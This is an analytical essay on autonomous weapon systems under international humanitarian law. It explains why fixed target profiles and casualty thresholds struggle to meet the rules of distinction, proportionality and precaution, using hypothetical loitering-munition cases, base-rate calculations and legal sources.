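# Predictability and Complexity in Autonomous Weapons: Why Fixed Rules May Not Meet the Standards of International Humanitarian Law

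## What does the law ask of an attacker, and where does the dilemma arise?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that states agreed on this in 2019. They did so in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. States agree much less on what the law requires of a commander. Much of the argument is about a trade-off. A weapon simple enough to predict may be too crude to spare civilians, while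 a weapon that adapts to its surroundings may spare more of them but leave its commander less able to say what it will do.

### How the weapon comes to fire

There was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons when Boulanin and colleagues wrote the SIPRI study, and states were still arguing over the wording in 2026. The definition above is based on function. It is close to those of SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and its development. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, has the same main title as the SIPRI study and much the same starting point.

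Defining autonomous weapons by function means that sophistication doesn't matter. A landmine counts as autonomous because the weight of whoever steps on it sets it off, and nobody has chosen that person. A drone that flies itself to the front and then waits for an operator to pick a target does not count, however advanced its navigation. Neither does software that only advises a human on targets.

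The weapon's sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in its surroundings. Software, or a pressure plate in a mine, compares the measurements with a target profile, which is the set of sensed characteristics that triggers the weapon to apply force. A target profile describes a type of thing, such as the infrared signature of a certain model of tank, rather than one particular tank. The person who activates the weapon has therefore approved only a description, and what the weapon strikes depends on what in its surroundings fits that description.

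Armed forces already have such weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a SIPRI count of 49 systems that met the ICRC's definition. The types in use included air-defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles, systems that protect tanks from projectiles, and some loitering munitions, which are a cross between a missile and a drone. Most ran on simple, rule-based software, and a human supervised almost all of them. By 2025 the ICRC was reporting that armed forces were adding artificial intelligence to targeting, developing swarms, and using the weapons against more types of target and in more situations.

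### What the attacker owes

The main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Some major military powers are not among them. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey have not signed it. Their absence matters less because the ICRC also lists the duties described here as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

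Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states this basic rule, and Articles 51 and 52 give the details. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank makes that contribution by its nature, and a hotel makes it by its use for as long as troops sleep there.

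Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Lawyers disagree about how far the principle of distinction applies to weapons themselves. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that it regulates how weapons are used and cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that some designs violate the principle before anyone uses them, because using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind.

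Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker's conduct is judged by what he or she could expect at the time. The Protocol does not specify how many civilian lives a given advantage is worth. "Excessive" is a standard, a norm whose content someone must settle by judgement in each case.

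Article 57 sets a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, then lists the practical precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

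Much depends on the meaning of "feasible". The ICRC's glossary entry *Precautions in attack* states that its meaning in practice remains controversial, partly because the importance and urgency of destroying a target can affect what counts as feasible.

All these duties bind people and the states or armed groups they fight for, not machines. Article 48 applies to the parties to the conflict, and Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC points out that a human always takes the decision to launch, although some proponents of autonomous weapons speak of the system making a "decision". Software can do technical work within an attack, but a person must still determine whether the attack is lawful and is accountable for it.

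Boulanin and colleagues found disagreement about what IHL requires. Some think it concerns only effects, so any mix of humans and machines is acceptable as long as the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to evaluate and make judgements during operations. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that, on either view, respect for the law presupposes that people can reliably foresee a weapon's effects and limit them.

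### Judging a strike before it has a target

With most weapons, the attacker judges the legality of a specific strike. An officer who fires a missile at a bridge knows the target and roughly when the missile will arrive, and can find out what is nearby. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where.

In a hypothetical attack, a commander launches a loitering munition, in this case a small aircraft with a warhead, over an area 10 km by 10 km. For two hours it searches the area for the enemy's air-defence radars. Its receiver picks up radio emissions, and when a signal matches the target profile, the munition dives on the source and explodes. It can make at most one strike. The area is mostly farmland, with a small town and a main road. The commander has good reason to think the area contains enemy radars but does not know where they are, and the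 enemy moves them.

Suppose the explosion endangers anyone within 50 metres, a circle of about 7,850 square metres. The search area is about 12,700 times as large. A commander who aimed an ordinary missile at one chosen radar would have to study one such circle, at one moment. The autonomous weapon could strike wherever a matching transmitter is switched on in the search area, at any time during the 120 minutes. The same radar might be in an empty field at 2:05 and beside a petrol station at 3:30.

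The legal judgement therefore has to come early. Boulanin and colleagues write that the decision to apply force is made further in advance than with traditional weapons, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. The ICRC takes a stricter view, treating each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, because no human can make an assessment between activation and strike. It cites a parallel in the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The commander must therefore ensure beforehand that every possible strike, across the whole area and the whole period, will be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" begins. How much foresight the law requires is also disputed.

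### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

People who argue over whether such a weapon is "predictable" often mean different things by the word. *Mystery Machines*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), identifies "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on transparency in military AI, treats predictability, reliability and understandability, among other things, as parts of transparency. Distinguishing four ideas helps the legal analysis.

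| Idea | The question it answers | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | What will the weapon do in given circumstances? | If a matching signal appears, the munition dives on its source |
| Foreseeable effects | What harm will come of using it in this place and period? | That depends on which radar is transmitting, and on who is near it |
| Reliability | How often does it perform as intended under stated conditions? | Say it dives on 95 of every 100 matching signals in trials |
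| Understandability | How far can a person grasp why it does what it does? | An operator can read the condition for a match and see why a signal met it |

The difference between the first two rows matters most. In 2019 the ICRC distinguished predictability in a narrow sense (knowing the process by which a weapon functions) from predictability in a broad sense (knowing the outcome). It first illustrated this with the anti-personnel mine. A mine may explode every time something above a certain weight presses on it, so it is reliable, its behaviour is predictable, and the reason it exploded is clear. Yet the soldier who lays it cannot know whether another soldier or a child will step on it. The ICRC made the same point with the anti-radar loitering weapon. The commander in the invented example can know exactly what triggers the munition without knowing whether anyone will be standing beside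 the radar.

A reliability figure of 95 in 100 means that the munition dives 95 times out of every 100 that it should. The figure doesn't measure the risk to bystanders, because even a munition that responded to every radar signal would still strike a radar beside a petrol station.

The legal weight of understandability is unsettled. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs it with predictability: an AI system should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. In principle, a weapon might behave the same way in every trial without anyone being able to explain why. The advocacy organisation Article 36 nonetheless argues that users who do not sufficiently understand a system lose predictability as well. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, opens by asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody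 can explain its outcome.

All four are matters of degree. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, and that one could in theory express how predictable anything else is as a probability.

### The two sides of the dilemma

According to Wood, critics say that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and that some are too unpredictable. A designer who tries to address one complaint may well make the other worse, as two versions of the invented munition show.

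In the first version, engineers write the target profile by hand, as one frequency band and one pulse pattern, and it stays the same throughout the flight. The commander can say in advance what will set the munition off. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats this as a strength of long-established systems, because operators are more likely to understand what might trigger force when target profiles are fixed and fairly simple. But this profile contains only a radio signal, so the munition dives when the signal matches, even if a family is sheltering next to the radar, the crew is trying to surrender, or a shift in the fighting has left the radar without military importance. The munition's behaviour is easy to predict because it responds to so little, but distinction and proportionality depend on some of the facts the profile omits.

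The second version also carries a camera and software trained on a large stock of images. It can refrain from striking when it detects people close to the radar, and it may recognise a radar whose crew has changed the signal, so it might act more like a careful human attacker. But the same software makes its response depend on learned patterns. The commander cannot read the conditions for a strike from those patterns, and is therefore less able to say, at activation, which radars the munition will strike. The ICRC warned in 2019 that artificial intelligence and machine learning can make the process unpredictable, adding to the uncertainty about outcomes that comes with every autonomous weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassification of targets under unfamiliar conditions among the dangers of AI-powered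 weapons. A shelled town full of smoke, for example, may not resemble any of the training images.

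## Why do fixed rules fall short of distinction and proportionality?

The hand-written version of the munition shares a weakness with all instructions written in advance, because whoever writes them has to guess what will matter when they are followed. Legal theorists discuss this problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because the legislature settles what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because what it requires on a particular bend depends on the weather, the traffic and the state of the road. The driver has to work that out on the spot, and a judge may have to work it out again later.

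### Deciding early and deciding late

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who acts under them and every court that judges past conduct must interpret them. A rule therefore tends to be worthwhile where similar situations recur often. People can also easily learn what a rule requires, which makes them more likely to comply. Simple target profiles appeal to commanders for a similar reason.

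A fixed rule does not always fit its purpose. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive where it forbids acts that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. The 50 km/h limit, for example, forbids driving at 55 on an empty, straight road at dawn, where nobody is in danger. The limit is also underinclusive, because it permits acts that it should forbid given its purpose, such as driving at 50 past a school in thick fog.

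The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why better drafting cannot entirely remove this problem, which he called the "open texture" of law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule could not foresee every combination of facts, and they had not decided what they wanted in the cases they did not foresee, such as whether to put quiet in the park ahead of a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Hart observed that legal systems often fall back on standards such as due care when circumstances vary too much to settle matters beforehand.

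Kaplow separates the question of when lawmakers decide a law's content from the question of how detailed that content is, which people often confuse. A speed limit with separate figures for fog, ice and school hours is still a rule, and it fits the conditions better than a single figure. So an argument that works against a crude rule in a weapon may not work against a detailed one. Designers can keep adding conditions if they know which facts will matter and the weapon's sensors can detect them, but both requirements are hard to meet in war.

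Munitions also differ from drivers, who can slow down when the speed limit is too high for the situation. Hand-written software can only check the conditions that someone wrote, so a person has to convert a standard into a rule before the software can apply it.

### Objects that are military for an afternoon

Both parts of the test in Article 52(2), effective contribution and definite advantage, depend on how an object relates to the fighting around it, but a sensor mostly detects the object itself.

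The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. An hour later, the army may have returned it to its owner with no change in its appearance. A camera can register the vehicle's shape, speed and direction, and perhaps the people in the back, but someone has to interpret the scene to tell whether those people are troops going to fight or villagers whom soldiers are evacuating.

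Objects can also become military objectives through their location or purpose. The munition's navigation system can locate a hill to within a few metres, but the hill's location makes it a military objective only if one side needs to hold it or deny it to the other. Purpose means intended future use, so it depends on what someone plans to do. A camera can show a bridge and a column of armoured vehicles two kilometres away, but not whether the column has orders to cross.

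The second part of the test is even harder to apply because no sensor on the munition measures military advantage. A radar guiding missiles may emit the same pulses as one a technician is testing in a depot. Since an object can lose its military status as the fighting changes, the ICRC rejects classifying objects in advance or by whole category. It makes some allowance for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to these targets.

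Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) defend the legality of autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop* and argue that critics underrate modern sensors. Sensors can measure an object's size and speed, identify its propulsion and material, intercept communications near it, and watch it for long periods. On the facts, this is a fair reply. Long observation can even provide evidence of how people use an object, as when a truck's nightly visits to an ammunition depot suggest that it is carrying ammunition. But someone still has to decide what the pattern means. If an engineer writes a rule that three visits to the depot make a truck a military objective, the rule will also cover the truck that collects the depot's rubbish.

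### People who gain and lose protection

The law depends even more on facts that leave no physical trace when the potential target is a person. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same scene whatever his motive. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals for personal gain, but if he steals to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the other side may attack him for as long as that lasts.

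Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds or sickness leave them defenceless, are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), and nobody may attack them. There is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to raise his hands can look much like one about to put the rifle to his shoulder. Wounded soldiers are no easier to identify. An unconscious soldier and a sniper both lie still, and a soldier in great pain may wave his arms or crawl towards the enemy to find a medic. A thermal camera registers a warm body and its movements, but someone has to judge from the whole scene whether the soldier is out of the fight, and the answer can change within seconds.

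The ICRC concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people. It adds that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might amount to denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that he or she is one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The legal threshold for doubt is itself a standard, so it is hard to program as a fixed level of confidence below which the weapon holds its fire. Schmitt and Thurnher write that the presumption applies only when there is enough doubt to hold back a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances, not whenever some doubt exists.

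A classifier with the same accuracy everywhere can leave much more doubt about its targets in one place than in another. Suppose that it correctly labels 95% of military trucks and 95% of civilian trucks. On a supply road near the front, 90 trucks in 100 are military. The classifier flags about 86 of them as military, along with half a civilian truck on average, so more than 99% of the flagged trucks are military. On a road out of a besieged town, only 2 trucks in 100 are military. The classifier flags about 2 military trucks and 5 civilian ones, so roughly 70% of the flagged trucks are civilian. An engineer could correct for this by building in the share of military traffic, but someone would have to estimate that share for the particular road and day.

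Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report on a SIPRI workshop where 27 legal experts discussed such questions. Most, if not all, agreed that engineers might be able to code "doubt" into a weapon. They also agreed that the code should supplement human evaluation, not replace it, as a fail-safe that can stop a strike after a person has judged it lawful.

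People can also misinterpret what they see. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack. A rule against firing on climbing aircraft would have saved the passengers, but it would also have protected an attacker that was climbing. Fixed rules are worth having because they can guard against some human errors, but this does not mean that a rule can settle which aircraft the crew may lawfully shoot down.

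### What "excessive" weighs

Proportionality compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage anticipated, so a bad outcome does not prove a violation. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack was lawful if five deaths were not excessive relative to the anticipated advantage. If the expected harm is excessive, the attack also counts as indiscriminate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the Protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks includes a proportionality condition.

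Some factors that determine civilian harm can be calculated, such as a weapon's blast radius, the strength of nearby walls and the usual number of people in a building at a given hour. But the ICRC also counts indirect harm, such as what happens to a town after an attacker damages its power supply. It sets no limit of time or distance on these effects, as long as the attacker can reasonably foresee them.

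The military advantage of an attack depends almost entirely on the state of the war. The requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct" excludes speculative gains but does not set a value for real ones. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. The attack made early in the conflict brings more advantage than the one made when the enemy is already in disarray. Similarly, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far behind the lines.

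States also disagree about how much of an operation to count when assessing military advantage. Several, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, hold that the attack should be assessed as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, and its example is close to the hypothetical case. If a force launches loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences, it may value each strike in the light of that attack. The value of one radar then depends on which other radars are still working and whether the bombers are still coming, neither of which the munition's sensors detect.

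Courts also have to apply the proportionality test. In *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried General Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the information at hand sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. One incident was the shelling of a crowd of about 200 people at a football match, including soldiers and many children. The judges considered that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be excessive, but they did not say how many soldiers would have changed that conclusion.

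A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia described the difficulty in a report published in 2000. It gave two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not rule out an air strike on an ammunition dump. In cases between these extremes, someone has to assign relative values to lives and military gains. The committee left that judgment to the "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would choose the same values, or that commanders from different military traditions would always agree in close cases.

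Some researchers have tried to write the test as a formula. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, let IH stand for the incidental harm of an attack and MA for its military advantage. The attack is legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the threshold of excessiveness. The formula captures something true, which is that the law tolerates more harm for a greater advantage. But the two quantities have no common unit. If IH is a number of civilians, then p is a number of civilians per unit of advantage, and it means nothing until someone has said what a unit of advantage is. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities are complex to quantify, and they make no claim about whether engineers could build such a system in practice.

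Their formula for minimising harm shows how translating the law into a formula can change it. It selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. If a small warhead is expected to kill two civilians for an advantage of 50, and a large one three civilians for an advantage of 80, the ratios are 0.04 and 0.0375. The formula therefore selects the large warhead, although it is expected to kill one more civilian. The law requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm as far as is feasible. A commander might decide that the small warhead does the job well enough, or that it gives up too much advantage, but the formula doesn't allow for that judgment.

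### Three civilians within 20 metres

Much cruder rules are easier to build and to predict. Suppose engineers give the munition a rule not to strike if more than three civilians are within 20 metres of the target. Suppose too that its camera never miscounts and always distinguishes civilians from soldiers, so any mistake comes from the rule alone.

At 2:40 the munition detects an old spare radar that a technician has switched on for a test. The radar still works and belongs to the enemy's armed forces, so it is arguably a military objective, but the enemy has several better ones and does not need it this month. A couple and their child have stopped beside it with a broken-down car. Three people do not exceed the munition's limit of three, so it dives and probably kills the whole family. It is hard to imagine a reasonable commander accepting three expected deaths for a spare radar.

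At 3:15 a mobile missile launcher, which is also in the munition's target profile, stops at the roadside and raises a missile towards a city. Four farm workers are within 20 metres, so the rule blocks the strike. The launcher's missile may kill dozens of people in the city. Four expected deaths are a grave harm, and lawyers could dispute whether the attack is proportionate, but a reasonable commander might well decide that it is.

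No single limit gives the right answer in both cases. It would have to be two or lower to spare the family, but four or higher to permit the strike on the launcher. The cases differ in the value of the target, which the rule does not include.

The 20-metre radius is also too small. The explosion endangers people up to 50 metres away, and a 20-metre circle covers only 16% of that area. A dozen people in a bus queue 35 metres from the radar would be left out of the count. Engineers could correct this particular problem by widening the circle.

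The formula can sort the two strikes correctly, but only after a person has judged the value of each target. Suppose the commander rates the spare radar at 2 and the launcher at 90, on a scale of 100, and sets p at 0.1. The ratios are 1.5 for the radar and about 0.04 for the launcher, so the formula forbids the first strike and permits the second. But if another commander rates the launcher at 30, its ratio rises to 0.13 and the second strike becomes illegal, even though nothing on the ground has changed. No measurement could show which rating is correct.

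### The rules that armed forces already use

Before a planned strike, Western military staffs often estimate collateral damage. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the American method, which estimates the likely number of casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the composition of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. They have no doubt that engineers could program an autonomous weapon to do something similar, because the method uses objective data and algorithms.

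They also make clear that the estimate determines who must approve the strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. A higher estimate requires a more senior officer, and the approving officer then weighs the harm against the advantage.

Casualty cut-off values have worked in much the same way. Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. The figure of 30 determined which strikes needed his approval. It was not a legal limit, and a strike likely to kill fewer civilians could still be unlawful.

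No-strike lists name hospitals, embassies, places of worship and other protected sites. They work relatively well as fixed rules because a site's function usually doesn't change from one week to the next, but they can become outdated. In May 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said its databases still showed the embassy at an earlier address, an explanation China rejected. A building also does not become a military objective just because it is missing from a no-strike list.

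In each of these practices, a person makes a judgment after the rule is applied. If the estimate is low, an officer still decides whether the target justifies the expected harm. An autonomous munition using the same estimate would strike without that further judgment. Moving the rule into the weapon therefore changes its function, even if engineers copy it word for word.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known proposal for putting rules inside the weapon. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an "ethical governor", software that checks each use of force a robot proposes before the weapon can fire. Programmers write the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement into it as constraints. The governor permits lethal force only if no coded prohibition forbids it and a coded obligation calls for it. It then searches the available weapons and ways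 of using them for an option that keeps civilian harm to an acceptable level, and withholds fire if there is none. Arkin argues that a robot can hold back where a frightened soldier would shoot, because it need not protect itself, and so might in time comply with the law better than soldiers do.

This is useful as a brake, because a check that can only veto a strike cannot turn a lawful attack into an unlawful one. But the governor depends on other parts of the system, or on people, to supply categories such as "combatant" and "acceptable harm". If the perception software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the governor will apply its constraints as if he were one. How much harm is acceptable depends on the importance of the target, which a person has to rate beforehand.

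Schmitt and Thurnher doubted in 2013 that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage well on their own. They make a more modest proposal, in which a person decides in advance how much civilian harm a type of target justifies and loads that figure into the weapon. They suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Since military advantage changes with circumstances, they say the threshold must be either very conservative or adjustable. If a fixed threshold of one is too high for the state of the conflict, the commander does not use the weapon.

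They also answer the charge that such figures are arbitrary. The law does not require precision from people either, only that the figure be reasonable. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, commanders have a "fairly broad margin of judgment". This answers the objection that nobody can prove a tank is worth one life rather than two, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about timing. A commander on the spot can judge the tank in front of him, while a commander who sets a threshold at launch has to judge every tank the weapon might meet, including one whose crew has abandoned it.

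Adjustable thresholds bring fixed rules closer to what the law requires. A commander could reset the threshold by radio as the battle changes, if the link holds and someone is following events closely enough to know that the threshold is out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect software that adjusts the threshold itself, allowing more harm for a group of tanks than for one alone, or for a tank driving towards the front than for one driving away. Such adjustments are sensible on average, but each is another rule that will not fit some cases. The tank driving towards the front may be flying a white flag, and the group may be wrecks being transported for scrap. Each adjustment also adds to the conditions the commander must keep in mind when predicting what the weapon will do.

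A preset threshold is most fairly described as storing the commander's judgement, rather than replacing it or only preparing it. The commander judges that up to one civilian death is not excessive for a tank of this kind, in this battle, today, and the weapon later applies that judgement. The judgement remains sound for as long as the facts behind it hold. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves insist that people make the actual proportionality decision, by launching the weapon into a particular place and choosing its settings, and that they remain fully responsible for it.

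Several other lawyers take a similar position. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog accepts that nobody has found a way to quantify the final weighing, but argues that autonomous weapons do not need to be able to do it themselves. In another post on the blog, Crootof agrees that commanders cannot currently delegate the proportionality analysis to a weapon, but rejects the conclusion that using one is therefore always unlawful. On this view, the failure of fixed rules limits where and when a commander may use the weapon, but does not make the weapon itself unlawful.

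States disagree about how far an attack can rely on human judgement made in advance. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States and the United Kingdom see no bar in IHL to relying heavily on autonomous functions, so long as the decisions reflect human agency and someone remains accountable. In their view, people may exercise their judgement well before the strike if the technology and the circumstances allow it. The opposing view is that the judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. Some participants at the SIPRI workshop thought that today's limits are technical and not legal, which would mean that better software could remove them. That seems doubtful for hand-written rules. Better sensors can supply more facts, but an engineer writing the rules still cannot know how much military value a radar will have days later.

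### A rule that errs towards not firing

A designer could let the rule err only toward restraint by making the weapon hold its fire whenever there is any doubt. This is legally attractive because IHL forbids many attacks but generally does not oblige anyone to attack. Failing to attack the missile launcher therefore breaks no law, however terrible the result for the city, and one half of the three-civilians example loses much of its legal force.

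For the other half, the designer can replace the limit of three with zero and widen the circle, so that the rule forbids a strike if any civilian is within 50 metres. The family beside the spare radar would now be safe. But a head count still misses some kinds of harm. The radar may stand next to an unstaffed pumping station that supplies a town with water, or next to a house, where a camera looking down on the roof cannot count the people inside.

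Counting civilians also does not help with distinction. If the radar's crew has come out with its hands up, there are still no civilians within 50 metres, because the crew members are soldiers. The designer could forbid a strike if any person is near the target, but this would protect almost every crewed radar as well as the crew. An enemy who learned of the rule could protect each radar by posting a guard beside it. A limit that counts only civilians invites the worse abuse of parking radars among houses. That is unlawful, but Schmitt and Thurnher note that weaker forces have feigned civilian or other protected status for centuries.

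Any threshold above zero, however low, can permit an unlawful strike. Even when the expected harm is proportionate, the attacker must still do what is feasible to reduce it. Suppose the limit is one civilian death, and a cyclist is passing an important radar when the munition finds it. One death may not be excessive for that radar. But if the munition could circle for 30 seconds while the cyclist rides on, the strike is hard to defend, because the attacker could have avoided the death with almost no military disadvantage. A designer can add an instruction to wait, but how long to wait again depends on what is feasible in the circumstances, since the radar may be about to switch off and move.

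A cautious rule works well where these complications are rare. If the commander has good grounds to believe that the area is empty of civilians, that everything matching the profile is in military use, and that its value will not change before the munition lands, the judgement made at launch is likely to hold for every strike. The choice of place, target and time then provides most of the protection, and the rule inside the weapon is there to catch the occasional mistake.

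## How can a simple, predictable weapon be used lawfully?

Naval crews have long relied on place, target and time in this way. Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, typically a fast-firing gun with its own radar. Once a crew member switches it to automatic, it fires at anything approaching the ship with the speed and course of a missile. Its software contains nothing about civilians, surrender or military advantage. The crew can still use it lawfully on the open sea, because hardly anything there except a missile moves like that.

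The legal judgements that are difficult in other cases are easy here. An incoming missile is a military objective, and it will still be one when the gun fires a few seconds later. Stopping it is clearly worth a great deal, unlike destroying the spare radar beside the broken-down car. There is usually nobody underneath. Over a city, debris from an intercepted missile can kill people, but the missile could also kill people if it got through.

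### Missiles, ships and radars

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, meets fewer of these conditions. It is a real counterpart of the hypothetical munition over the farmland. *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure from the weapon's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and "fire and forget", meaning it needs no guidance after launch.

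Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes how the Harpy drone attacks. Its seeker searches for radar signals along and across the flight path. When it detects one, software compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically, and its warhead explodes just above the radar. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the drone can break off the dive and resume its search. If the drone finds no radar, it destroys itself over an area its users chose beforehand.

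The library limits the type of target, and self-destruction ends the search. The drone's ability to break off a dive gives civilians limited protection because it depends on losing the radar signal. If the radar keeps transmitting beside a crowded bus stop, the dive continues. Nobody has to follow the drone after launch, so there may be no operator to stop it. Protecting civilians therefore depends mostly on what the commander knows about the area before launch.

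### The same recogniser on two coasts

As with the trucks on two roads, invented figures for radars show how much the choice of area matters. Suppose a weapon's recogniser, the software that matches sensor data to the target profile, finds 95% of enemy radars. It also wrongly flags 2% of the civilian objects that resemble them, such as weather radars and the navigation radars on boats. If there are M enemy radars and C similar civilian objects in the search area, the share of flags that are correct is

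0.95M / (0.95M + 0.02C)

On a busy coast with 5 enemy radars and 500 similar civilian objects, the recogniser flags about 4.75 radars and 10 civilian objects, so only 32% of its flags are correct. On a quiet coast with 5 radars and 20 such objects, the same recogniser flags about 4.75 radars and 0.4 civilian objects, so 92% of its flags are correct.

| Enemy radars | Similar civilian objects | Radars flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Correct flags |
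|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| 5 | 20 | 4.75 | 0.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 2 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 99% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 70% |

To reach 92% on the busy coast, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags 25-fold, from 2% to 0.08%. A commander can get the same result by using the weapon on the quiet coast, as long as the enemy has put radars there.

Even a figure of 92% does not by itself make an attack lawful. If the munition strikes the first object it flags, and each flagged object is equally likely to come first, there is about one chance in 13 that it will hit a civilian object. A commander who could feasibly locate the 20 civilian radars and exclude them from the search area would have to do so.

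The last row of the table shows how the share of correct flags can change during a war. If the enemy loses or switches off four of its five radars, the share on the quiet coast falls from 92% to 70%, although the weapon and the civilian traffic have not changed. Once there are no enemy radars left, every flag is a mistake.

All these results also assume that the 2% holds everywhere. It came from trials on one mix of civilian radars, and a coast with a different mix might produce many more false flags.

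### A trigger that fits everyone

An anti-personnel mine behaves predictably, but its false-flag rate in the calculation is 100%. If 20 soldiers and 20 civilians use the same path, the person who sets off the mine is as likely to be a civilian as a soldier, so civilians are safe only if they stay away from the mine.

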